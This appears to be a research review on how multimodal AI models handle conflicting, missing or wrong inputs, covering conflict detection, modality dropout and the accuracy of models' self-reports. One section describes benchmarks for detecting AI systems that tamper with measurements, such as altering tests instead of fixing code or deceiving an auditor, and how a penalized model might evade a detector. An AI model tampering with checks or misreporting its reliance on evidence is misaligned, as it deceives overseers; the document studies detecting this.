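| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 55.1% | 3.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 39.1% | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 57.7% | 16.2% | 46.3% |
| Grok 3 | 15.1% | 58.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |
| Six open models | 3.7% to 5.9% | 19.3% to 48.6% | 1.9% to 3.5% | 13.9% to 47.3% |

The hint helped every model, so the models were able to detect many errors that they didn't report without it. But every question contained an error, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100%. The study can't show how often the hint would make a model report an error in a question that has none.

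Wu, Kale and Raghunathan tested whether conflicts are harder to detect across modalities than within one (*Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, October 2025). For each of 500 images paired with questions, they had GPT-4o write a description that implied a different answer from the image. They made two more versions of each conflict, one between two descriptions and one between two images. They measured the share of responses that mentioned the conflict.

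Models noticed conflicts about 90% of the time when both pieces of evidence were in the same modality, but the rate fell as low as 3% when the evidence was split between modalities. Models also detected conflicts between two English or two Chinese news stories far more often than between an English story and a Chinese one. Weak image reading or weak Chinese therefore can't be the main cause of the gap. Telling the models to report conflicts raised the rates, but the gap remained.

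Wu and colleagues attribute missed conflicts to an imbalance in attention. Text contributed more than images to the models' internal computation, and English more than Chinese. When they increased attention to the weaker input, conflict detection rose by up to 43 percentage points between languages and by 18 between text and images.

The proposed fix changes how developers arrange training data. Ordinary training mixes text-only examples with examples about an image, so a model can handle each kind well without balancing text against images. Wu and colleagues instead joined a text task and an unrelated image task into one example and trained the model to answer both. This doubled Qwen2.5-VL's detection of text-image conflicts, a far larger gain than the same data gave as separate examples, although none of the training examples contained a deliberate conflict. Accuracy on several difficult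 image benchmarks also rose by 1.2% to 4.4%. The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and they didn't show whether the fix still helps models that reason before answering.

### Reasoning models that keep a false statement

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to check it against the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (November 2026), Lyu, Shi and Wang tested whether ten open reasoning models do so. They inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, such as one giving the wrong color for a person's cap, and let the model continue with the image still available. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

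On photographs of everyday scenes, the models recovered and gave the right answer 50% of the time, and the answer implied by the false sentence 46% of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they stayed correct 94% of the time. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the failures, because recovery was only 47.5% on questions that a model had answered with over 99% confidence. Recovery was higher on charts (69%) and math problems (78%), where a false number is more likely to lead to an odd result.

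The models corrected themselves far more often when a written description replaced the photograph. Recovery rose to 86% on average, although one of the ten models did slightly worse with text. This resembles the gap Wu and colleagues found, because with the photograph, the false sentence is text and the evidence against it is an image.

Recovery also depended on where the false sentence appeared. When the researchers moved it from the model's reasoning to the user's question, recovery rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma 4. A model that recovers well from a user's mistakes may therefore recover poorly from mistakes in its own reasoning, or the reverse. The researchers wrote the false sentences themselves, so models might respond differently to errors they produce on their own.

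In Lyu and colleagues' study, increasing attention to the image hardly helped, changing recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points in the two models tested. Models that kept the false sentence were already attending to the right object. Wu and colleagues got much larger gains from a similar change, but their models only had to compare two inputs, while Lyu and colleagues' models had to question a sentence in their own reasoning. The models that ended up with the false answer almost never questioned it.

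Training worked better. The researchers trained two models on examples in which the reasoning checks a false sentence against the image and corrects it. Recovery across all three kinds of question rose from 61% to 88% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70% to 85% for MiMo-VL-7B. Similar training on examples that began with true sentences gave 70% and 59%, respectively, so the gain came from practice at correcting errors.

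### The cost of false alarms

A system can catch more conflicts simply by questioning more of its inputs, including true ones. Lyu and colleagues also tried adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted sentence. On photographs, this raised recovery for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. But when the inserted sentence was true, some models began to question it, and Kimi-VL's accuracy on chart questions fell from 100% to 77.6%.

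False alarms matter most when real conflicts are rare. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose sources agreed and altered one source page for each query to state a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation in 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals. Jev 1.13 reported it in 66.7% and 17.7%. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the correct alarm rate gives 49 points for both models, so that measure doesn't reflect Jev's higher false alarm rate.

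Suppose that 1% of searches return a false page, about the same share as in CONFLICTS, and that the sources otherwise agree. In 1,000 searches, Gemini would catch about 5 of the 10 false pages and raise about 31 false alarms. Jev would catch about 7 but raise about 175 false alarms, so users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

The damage also depends on what the system does after an alarm. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the extra errors caused by unreliable documents. Let ρ be the share of questions with an unreliable document, α the share of these that the detector misses, and γ the share of the other questions that set off a false alarm. The error rate is ε in normal operation, β after any alarm, and ζ when the detector misses a problem. Their formula can be rearranged as:

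extra errors = ρ(β − ε) + ρα(ζ − β) + (1 − ρ)γ(β − ε)

The second term is the error added by missed conflicts, and the third is the error added by false alarms. Suppose ρ = 0.1, α = 0.2, γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05, β = 0.10 and ζ = 0.60. Missed conflicts then add 1 percentage point and false alarms add 0.45. If the model gets worse at answering after an alarm, and β rises to 0.25, missed conflicts add 0.7 points and false alarms add 1.8. A false alarm doesn't reduce accuracy if the model answers just as well after it, though it may still waste the reader's time.

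### Reporting a disagreement or resolving it

Reporting every disagreement lets the reader see the evidence and judge it, but it makes answers longer and can make a false claim look as credible as a true one. Pointing out a conflict to a model can also cause it to abandon a correct answer. In the TruthfulQA test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 207 of the 250 questions with detected conflicts on its first attempt. Its second attempt corrected 16 of the 43 wrong answers but changed 8 right answers to wrong ones. Another model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contained the claim that chewing it was illegal.

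Resolving a disagreement between sources gives the reader a usable answer, but a wrong choice is hard to notice if the system discards the source it rejected. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash misidentified the type of conflict in 30% of queries, so a system that chose a rule based on the conflict type, without telling the reader, would often apply the wrong one.

A reasonable compromise is for the system to resolve a conflict only when the reason is easy to check, and to state that reason in the answer. For example, a reader can quickly confirm that one vitamin D guideline is newer than the other. When the sources differ in opinion, or nothing shows which one is right, the system should report both. An assistant that receives a note describing clear lungs and an X-ray showing a white patch should tell the doctor about the mismatch, even if it is confident about the image. The note may belong to another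 patient, and the doctor would then have to correct the record as well as the diagnosis.

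## Staying reliable when inputs that usually agree stop agreeing

Hospital notes and X-rays rarely contradict each other, so a model trained on hospital records gets little practice with contradictions. If the two always agree in training, the model can get every example right by reading only the note, which is easier than reading the image. Training penalizes a model only slightly for ignoring images that add little information, and not at all when the note alone is always enough. The model's reliance on the note becomes apparent only when the note and the image disagree.

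### How a relationship can change while each input looks normal

Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show a white patch and half of its notes report pneumonia. In the training data, the two always match. Then a software fault starts attaching notes to random patients.

| X-ray | Note | Share in training | Share after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Pneumonia | 50% | 25% |
| White patch | Clear lungs | 0% | 25% |
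| Clear | Pneumonia | 0% | 25% |
| Clear | Clear lungs | 50% | 25% |

Half the X-rays still show a patch and half the notes still report pneumonia, so a program that monitors each input separately would find nothing unusual. If X₁ is the image and X₂ is the note, P(X₁) and P(X₂) stay the same, but the joint distribution P(X₁, X₂) changes. A model that uses only the X-ray still describes every X-ray correctly, but the accuracy of a model that uses only the note drops from 100% to 50%.

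*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The pictures were shuffled among the questions, so each was still an ordinary picture but no longer belonged to its question. Accuracy fell from 50.8% to 39.9%, almost as low as with no picture (38.9%). A version of the model trained only on text scored 47.2%, so learning to use pictures made the model less accurate when the pictures didn't match the questions.

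*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case where two features match in every training example. If every training photo of a husky contains snow and no other photo does, a husky detector and a snow detector get identical scores. More training on the same kind of data can't show which one the developer wanted.

### Checking sensors against each other

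Engineers have long handled this problem by installing several sensors for the same quantity. Suppose two thermometers hang in one room, and each has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. One reads 20.0 and the other 23.0. Either reading would be normal on its own. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the readings is:

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 degrees

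The gap of 3.0 degrees is therefore about 4.2 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, two working thermometers would differ this much only about once in 45,000 readings, so a monitoring program should flag a fault.

A lower threshold catches smaller faults but raises more false alarms. At three standard deviations, or 2.1 degrees, working thermometers would set off the alarm in 0.27% of readings. With one reading a minute, that is about four false alarms a day. The program could wait for several large gaps in a row before sounding the alarm, but it would then detect real faults later.

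If two thermometers measuring the same temperature read 20.0 and 23.0 degrees, the first could be reading too low or the second too high. If a third reads 20.2, the second is probably faulty, because the other two nearly agree. A third reading of 21.5 wouldn't help, because it is equally far from both. And if two thermometers failed in the same way, their agreement would make the working one look faulty.

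The gap can also be real. If someone opened a window beside the first thermometer, both thermometers may be correctly measuring the air around them. Other measurements can help distinguish this from a fault. For example, if the air near the second thermometer really is 23 degrees, a heater there with its own thermostat should have switched off.

### When agreement is misleading

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources make their errors independently. Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

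3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If two of the sources copied the third, all three would be wrong together, and the majority would be wrong 10% of the time.

The difference is even larger when all three agree. Independent sources agree on 73% of questions, and their shared answer is wrong about 0.14% of the time. Copies of one source agree on every question and are still wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra copies add no evidence.

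A search system that counts web pages would treat ten copies of one news report as ten independent sources. A better system would group pages by origin, using shared sentences, links to the same study and publication dates, and then count each group once. This works less well when pages reword the original or don't name it. If the system can't determine where the pages got their information, it shouldn't present the number of pages as evidence.

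A patient's file has the same problem. If a colleague wrote the note after looking at the X-ray, the note partly repeats the X-ray's evidence, along with any mistake the colleague made in reading it, so the blood test is a more independent check.

Two AI models can also agree on a falsehood. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier for detecting these shared errors. When probes of two models' activations both classify a claim as true, the classifier uses both models' activations to distinguish true claims from shared errors. It needs labeled examples of both, which people overseeing a model on new questions won't have. The paper therefore also considers scores that don't need such labels, such as how close either probe was to rejecting the claim.

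### Training models to work without an input

One training remedy breaks the agreement between inputs on purpose. *Modality dropout* works as follows:

1. For each training example, a program decides at random whether to remove each modality.
2. It replaces a removed modality with a placeholder, such as zeros or a special token.
3. The model predicts the answer from what remains, and training adjusts it as usual.

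Because the note is sometimes missing, the model has to learn to read the X-ray too.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, applied this to systems that predict a shopper's next purchase from product images and text. During training, they randomly removed all the images or all the text from a shopper's history. When 95% of items were missing images or text, systems trained this way kept 61% of their normal accuracy, compared with 22% for systems trained without it. The change took four lines of code and had almost no effect on accuracy when nothing was missing.

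Dropout can reduce accuracy on complete inputs if the program removes modalities too often. In *AffectVerse* (2026), a paper on an emotion recognition model, the performance gap between complete and incomplete inputs was 5.12% without dropout. Removing modalities 30% of the time shrank the gap to 0.66% but lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95%. A rate of 15% cut the gap by 63% and lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.57%.

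### Removing the most useful input more often

A fixed dropout rate treats all inputs alike, although a model may depend mostly on one of them. Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapKO*, adjust the rates during training:

1. The model trains for a while with the current rates.
2. The program tests it on every combination of inputs, using examples set aside for this purpose.
3. From these results, it computes each input's Shapley value, the input's average contribution across all combinations.
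4. It raises the removal rate for inputs that contribute more than average and lowers it for the others.

The starting rate r leaves all d inputs in place half the time, so (1 − r)ᵈ = 0.5. With three inputs, r is about 0.21. The program then subtracts the smallest Shapley value from all of them and rescales the results into weights that add up to 1. The new rate for input m is:

rate = r × (weight of m / average weight)^δ

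The setting δ controls how strongly the rates respond, and fixed limits keep them from becoming too high or too low. If the Shapley values are 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, the weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. With δ = 0.5 and a minimum rate of 0.02, the program removes the three inputs 29%, 21% and 2% of the time.

Nizam and colleagues tested the method on detecting prostate cancer from three kinds of MRI image (T2w, ADC and DWI). The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer above a randomly chosen patient without it.

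| Images available | No dropout | Fixed dropout | ShapKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2w | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.663 |
| ADC | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| DWI | 0.773 | 0.818 | 0.842 |
| T2w and ADC | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| T2w and DWI | 0.777 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| ADC and DWI | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.887 |

Dropout improved results even when no images were missing. But the gains from ShapKO don't quite fit the explanation for it. DWI is the most useful single image, so removing it more often during training should help most when DWI is unavailable. Compared with no dropout, ShapKO gained only 0.007 to 0.028 when DWI was missing and 0.047 to 0.078 when it was present. The results also varied a lot between the five test splits, with a standard deviation of 0.143 for ShapKO with ADC alone.

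Because exact Shapley values soon take too much computation as inputs are added, Nizam and colleagues suggest testing only a sample of the combinations.

### Reconstructing missing inputs or leaving them out

Developers can train a network to fill in a missing input from those that remain, instead of training the model to cope without it. During training, they hide one modality in complete examples, and the network learns to predict it from the others. It usually predicts the model's internal representation of the modality, which is simpler than recreating every pixel of an image. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a recommendation system that lost only about 12% of its performance when 90% of the item images or descriptions were missing. According to the review, the network also has fewer examples to learn from when a modality is often missing.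 One method, RedCore, compensates by adjusting how much each modality counts in training.

Reconstruction can recover only information that the remaining inputs also contain. If only the blood test contains the white-cell count, a network can guess a typical count from the note but can't recover the real one. A reconstructed input is also a poor check on the others, because a network that infers an X-ray from a note will tend to produce one that agrees with the note. The system should therefore mark the X-ray as reconstructed and never count it as a second source.

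Leaving out a missing modality loses information, while filling it in may add false information. *Inference-Time Dynamic Modality Selection for Incomplete Multimodal Classification* (2026) calls this the "discarding-imputation dilemma". For each example, the paper's method, DyMo, reconstructs the missing modalities and keeps only those it estimates will add useful information about the answer. This requires a model that can work with any combination of inputs.

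Sui and colleagues tested DyMo on three datasets containing only text and images, and removed every image. On all three, it scored 0.8 to 8.8 points lower than a model that received a blank placeholder instead. They suggest that text alone contains too little information to reconstruct an image, and that such methods work better when several other modalities remain.

### When an extra modality makes a model less reliable

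In their main experiments, Sui and colleagues compared three arrangements: training and testing with text and images, training and testing with text alone, and training with both but testing without images. They tested nine model designs on each of three datasets, giving 27 settings. The datasets covered hateful memes, chest X-rays with reports, and sentences that a photograph either supports or contradicts. They measured performance by F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

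In all 27 settings, the model trained on both text and images did worse without images than the model trained on text alone. In the worst case, on the sentences about photographs, removing the images lowered its F1 from 86.64 to 66.35, while the text-only model scored 81.85.

Removing the images from the full models' inputs lowered F1 by 4.7 points on average, but models trained only on text scored just 1.4 points below the full models. The other 3.3 points therefore reflect how the full models had learned to combine their inputs, rather than the information in the images. This effect varied widely. In six of the 27 settings, the text-only model was less than half a point ahead of the full model without images, which is about as much as results varied between training runs.

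The researchers compared the layers of each full model with those of its text-only counterpart to find where the full model depended on images. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix and responds much more strongly to some directions in the input than to others. They measured the angles between the strongest directions in the two models, which range from 0 degrees when the directions are the same to 90 degrees when they are perpendicular. In the layers that combine text and images, larger average angles were correlated with larger losses when images were missing (a correlation of 0.91). In the worst case, the average angle was 16 degrees in one of these layers and about 2 degrees in the final layer.

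The proposed remedy, *geodesic unlearning*, edits a single layer after training. It rotates the layer's strongest directions 75% of the way toward those of the text-only model and leaves the rest unchanged. The table compares its results for the worst-case model with those of joint training, in which the model learns from each example with and without its image.

| Model | F1 with text and images | F1 with text alone |
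|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both | 86.64 | 66.35 |
| Training on text alone | – | 81.85 |
| One-layer edit | 86.53 | 74.41 |
| Joint training | 85.70 | 79.92 |
| Joint training, then the edit | 86.51 | 80.09 |

The edit closed about half of the gap to the text-only model and barely affected performance with images. Joint training closed more of the gap but lowered performance by almost a point when images were available. On BLIP-2, a vision-language model, the edit made no difference, while joint training raised F1 without images from 70.64 to 75.05.

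It is less clear why the edit works. A simpler edit that mixes the directions in a straight line and then rescales the result reached only 66.84, which Sui and colleagues take as evidence for rotating the directions instead. But 75% of the way from one direction to the other, the two methods' results differ by at most about 4 degrees, even if the original directions are 90 degrees apart. It would be surprising if such a small difference explained a gap of 7.6 points.

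If software can detect that an image is missing, it could take the simpler option of switching to a text-only model. The edit already requires such a model as its target, and that model did better without images than any of the remedies. This is practical with two modalities, but a system with ten would need over a thousand models to cover every combination.

### Preparing for inputs that are present but wrong

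Learning to work without an image doesn't teach a model to handle a wrong one. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to decline blank images still accepted most wrong ones.

As a precaution, developers can measure whether the relationship between modalities holds across settings. *MMDG-Bench* (2026) proposes a score for this. For each setting, it builds a table of how closely each category in one modality matches each category in another, such as the sound of chopping and the sight of pouring. It then computes the rank correlation between the tables for every pair of settings and averages the results. In videos of people cooking in different kitchens, the relationships between sight, sound and motion stayed largely the same. A low score would suggest that a relationship learned in one setting may fail in another.

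*Beyond Invariance* (2026) describes a method for acting on such differences. The method replaces one learned feature at a time with its value from another setting and measures how much the prediction changes. It suppresses features that hardly change the prediction, keeps those with a large and consistent effect, and reduces the influence of those whose effect is large but varies between settings. An X-ray assistant might ignore the scanner's brand, keep the white patch and give less weight to a phrase that only some hospitals use for pneumonia. The method also replaces pairs of features from different modalities, because two inputs can have a joint effect that neither has alone.

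These approaches need data in which the relationship varies. Daniels and colleagues address the case where the labeled data contain no such variation, but some new, unlabeled data do. Their method, ACE, works like this:

1. It trains two classifiers to give the right answer on all the labeled examples.
2. It finds the new examples on which they disagree most.
3. It trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples and leaves the others alone.
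4. A person labels a few of the disputed examples to show which classifier learned the intended feature.

With the husky photos, one classifier might learn to recognize dogs and the other snow. The developer has to set a minimum for how often the two features point to different labels in the new data, and a poor choice can remove most of the benefit. In a test with photos of birds whose backgrounds usually matched their species, ordinary training reached 51.1% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. ACE reached 70.9% with a minimum of 50%, but only 53.9% with a minimum of 10%. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the photo's brightness.

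### Detecting tampered measurements

Redundant measurements offer little protection if something changes them all at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AI systems that manipulate several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. For example, a coding model could alter a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

In one of their four datasets, short computer programs simulate robbing a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed list of the contents includes "Diamond". A program can make all three falsely indicate that the diamond is there by leaving a hard rock in the vault and rewriting the code that reports the shine and prints the list.

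| Case | Diamond still there | Shine | Hardness | Printed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Failed tampering | No | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Successful tampering | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The detector must distinguish real success from successful tampering. It can learn from *trusted* examples, which are simple enough for people to know that nobody tampered with them. It also receives *untrusted* examples, which are more complicated and come with measurements but no label for whether the diamond is there.

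One of the most successful methods learns from failed tampering. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements from the program, then trained a probe on its activations to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed. They hoped that successful tampering would produce activations similar to those of failed tampering, even though its measurements all agree. They scored detectors by how often they ranked a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.95 on the diamond dataset and 0.86 on stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits.

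No method did much better than simple baselines on a dataset of incorrect programs that passed all their tests. That dataset is closer to real use, but it contains no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence for the methods to learn from. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the methods would detect a model that had learned to tamper on its own.

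Daniels and colleagues repeated the probe tests in 2025 and got higher scores, 0.985 and 0.961, possibly because of random differences in training. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond dataset without using any untrusted measurements, so it could be useful against a system that never leaves traces of failed attempts. On the stories, it did worse than the probe but much better than the simple baselines.

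Another approach is to look for any unusual process inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the usual reason the measurements look good, then testing whether that reason still applies in a new case. If a camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, an image of a diamond produced for any other reason should raise an alarm.

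So far, simple statistical versions of this idea have worked unevenly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors learned what normal activations looked like from easy, correct examples. The best detector scored an average of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and it had access to unlabeled test examples, which would not be available the first time a failure occurred. No detector worked on every task. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* links the poor results on Llama to a smaller difference between Llama's activations in the two kinds of context.

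Redwood Research, which built the benchmark, argues in *Measurement Tampering Detection as a Special Case of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that tampering should be easier to detect than AI errors in general, because the measurements are sufficient to judge the outcome unless someone interferes, so a detector only has to recognize interference. It concedes that it has no precise definition of tampering. One commenter on the post objects that if developers penalize a model for detected tampering during training, the model may learn behavior that has the same effects but falls just outside the detector's definition.

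The method also may not apply often. A commenter on *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection*, Redwood's post about the datasets, argues that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do. Three tests can show whether a diamond is in a vault, but it is much harder to think of three independent tests for whether an economic policy will work.

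## Testing what models say about their own use of evidence

The easiest way to find out which inputs shaped an answer is to ask the model. A *self-report* is a model's statement about which inputs its answer depended on, or whether they were enough. A doctor could ask the assistant whether the X-ray affected its diagnosis and get a reply in seconds, without running an ablation. The reply is useful only if it matches what the model does when the X-ray is missing. Javadov and colleagues designed a test of this match for vision-language models.

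### How the test works

Each item has a question and two inputs. In one task, the inputs are a film's plot summary and its poster, and the model must list the film's genres. The researchers run the model with the plot alone, the poster alone, and both. They do this once with a prompt that requests only the answer, and once with a prompt that also requests a self-report.

When the model has only one input, it gives its answer and then the answer it would give with both. It also labels its input either sufficient, meaning the other input would not change the answer, or insufficient, meaning it would. When the model has both inputs, it gives its answer and then the answer it would have given from each input alone.

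The researchers compare these statements with the answers the model gives when it receives the inputs in question. They don't need to know the film's real genres, because they only compare the model's answers with each other. Four numbers summarize the reports made with one input:

- *Predicted change* is the share of items on which the model names a different answer for the case where it has both inputs.
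- *Executed change* is the share of items on which the model's answer really is different once it has both.
- *Precision* is the share of "insufficient" labels that the researchers confirm, because restoring the input changes the answer.
- *Recall* is the share of changed answers that the model had labeled "insufficient" beforehand.

### One film worked by hand

Take an invented film in which two sisters inherit a lighthouse and read their late father's diaries. Suppose a model gives these answers:

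| Prompt | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Plot | Drama. With the poster as well: Drama. Sufficient. |
| Self-report | Both | Drama, Horror. From the plot alone: Drama, Horror. From the poster alone: Horror. |
| Plain | Plot | Drama |
| Plain | Poster | Horror |
| Plain | Both | Drama, Horror |

Given only the plot, the model predicts that its answer will not change. When it also receives the poster, its answer changes from "Drama" to "Drama, Horror", so this item counts toward executed change but not predicted change. It is also a silent sufficiency failure because the model labeled the plot sufficient.

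The report made with both inputs is also wrong. According to the model, the plot alone would have produced the full answer, but in the plain runs neither input produces it alone, so the model needed both.

Suppose that restoring the poster changes the answer for 70 of 100 films, and that the model labels the plot insufficient for 10 films, 8 of which are among the 70. Precision is 8/10, or 80%, and recall is 8/70, or 11%. The precision is only 10 percentage points higher than the 70% that random labels would average.

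### Results for ten models

Javadov and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. Besides identifying the genres of 300 films, the models classified 384 mathematical functions as even, odd or neither, from a formula or a graph. They also computed the maximum flow through 128 networks, from a table of numbers or a drawing, and answered 55 questions about driving scenes. Each scene had six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three.

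Ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input to withhold make 80 settings. Executed change was higher than predicted change in 78 of them. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers. The table gives the median over the 20 settings for each task.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | Labeled insufficient | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
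| Functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| Network flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100.0% | 58.6% |

On the two mathematical tasks, both inputs contain the same information, so a model is right to say that one of them is enough to solve the problem. But it can be wrong about its own ability to solve the problem from that input. Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, solved 71.9% of the flow problems from the table of numbers but only 21.9% from the drawing.

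The gap between 9.6% and 70.1% on film genres arises partly because the question asks for a single guess. Suppose that after reading a plot, a model would keep the answer "Drama" with 30% of the posters the film might have, and that the other 70% would lead to ten different genre lists, each 7% likely. "Drama" is still the most likely answer, so even a model with accurate estimates of these probabilities would predict it every time, giving a predicted change of zero and an executed change of 70%.

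The sufficiency label is a fairer test, because that same model should choose "insufficient". The tested models rarely chose it for films, which is better evidence that they overrate the evidence they have. The labels they did give on films were not very informative. For the eight open models, precision was a median of only 6.4 percentage points higher than for random labels. On driving scenes, the labels were much better than chance and caught more than half of the changes.

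When the models had both inputs, they overstated how often one input alone would have produced the same answer. In 48.8% of film cases, they reported that only the plot would have reproduced their answer, but the plain runs showed this in 25.5%. In 14.3% of cases, they reported that neither input alone would have been enough, but the actual figure was 38.0%.

### Whether the prompt explains the gap

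The self-report prompt told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and called this the expected answer. A model might have followed this cue without considering the missing input, so Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on two of the larger open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Removing the cue roughly tripled median predicted change on films, from 10.3% to 32.0%, but this was still well below the executed change of 68.8% for the same settings. Across the four new wordings and all the tasks, executed change was higher than predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in eight and lower in four.

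The main results come from models that answered without reasoning first. The researchers could properly test whether reasoning first helps on only two small Gemma models. Some of the Qwen models reasoned for so long that they rarely reached an answer. For the Gemma models, the median gap between executed and predicted change was 42.1 points without reasoning and 40.9 with it.

Reasoning helped in one situation, when Gemma 4 E2B had a poster but no plot. The share of posters it called insufficient rose from 5.9% to 56.7%, recall rose from 6.2% to 58.1%, and precision hardly fell. Even then, the model predicted that the plot would change its answer for only 45.5% of the posters, although the plot changed it for 92.5%.

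A more serious problem is that asking for a report changes the answer. For the open models, switching from the plain prompt to the self-report prompt changed a median of 59.8% of the genre lists produced from one input. The longer prompt also lowered performance by a median of 3.6 points across all tasks, and by 18.4 points on flow problems with both inputs.

The main comparison takes the answer with one input from the self-report prompt and the answer with both inputs from the plain prompt. Using the plain prompt for both lowered executed change on films from 72.2% to 60.6% for the open models, so the gap doesn't depend on mixing prompts. But 60.6% is almost the same as the 59.8% of lists that changed when only the instructions changed. Many of the changes may therefore reflect unstable genre lists rather than important information in the poster.

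The scoring rule adds to this instability, because adding or dropping one genre counts as a new answer. If two lists count as the same when they share at least half of their combined genres, executed change for the open models falls to 22.1% and predicted change to 0.4%. The finding that executed change exceeds predicted change is much more secure than the 70.1% figure.

### Driving scenes and the case for self-reports

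The driving questions come with labels showing which camera view contains the evidence for the answer, so Javadov and colleagues could check the models' reports against these labels, which don't depend on the models' behavior. The labeled views clearly mattered, because models were a median of 27.9 points more accurate when given the set of views that included the labeled one than when given the other set.

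When a model had all six views, its report pointed to the labeled set alone in 283 of 504 cases (56%). The researchers also tried to identify the important set from the model's behavior, by checking which set on its own reproduced the model's answer. This check pointed to the labeled set alone in only 152 cases (30%). The self-reports did significantly better than the check for seven of the ten models and significantly worse for none.

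Behavior did worse partly because both sets often led to the same answer, so the comparison couldn't distinguish between them. When each method was scored only on the questions where it gave a single set, the reports were right 97.3% of the time and behavior 86.9%. This comparison is less strict because those questions differed between the two methods.

This shows that models can often judge support, meaning they can tell which pictures contain the evidence. It doesn't establish reliance, because a model can point to the right camera even if it would have guessed the same answer without that camera's picture. The task also has only 52 labeled questions, and the front camera had the evidence in 38 of them, so always naming the set with the front camera would be right at least 73% of the time.

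### Editing the details an explanation mentions

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) test a model's explanation by changing the visual detail it mentions, which is a less crude test than removing the entire image. In one example, a model identifies a racket and explains that it has a stringed hitting surface. An image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, and software checks that the rest of the picture is mostly unchanged. The model then gives the same answer and mentions the strings again.

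An unchanged answer can be correct. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, it should still recognize the car after the headlights are removed, but it should stop mentioning them. Another language model therefore judges both the new answer and the new explanation. Across 300 pairs of images and questions, the share of edits for which both were consistent with the edited image ranged from 44% for Gemma 3 27B to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Gemini's score fell to 54%.

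A model can fail this test because it didn't notice the edit, so some failures may be vision errors rather than false accounts of a decision. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the model used the detail either.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

Explanations can contain useful information even if many of them are wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help a second model predict what the first will do. The test has four steps:

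1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

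The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the second model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations mislead the second model on average.

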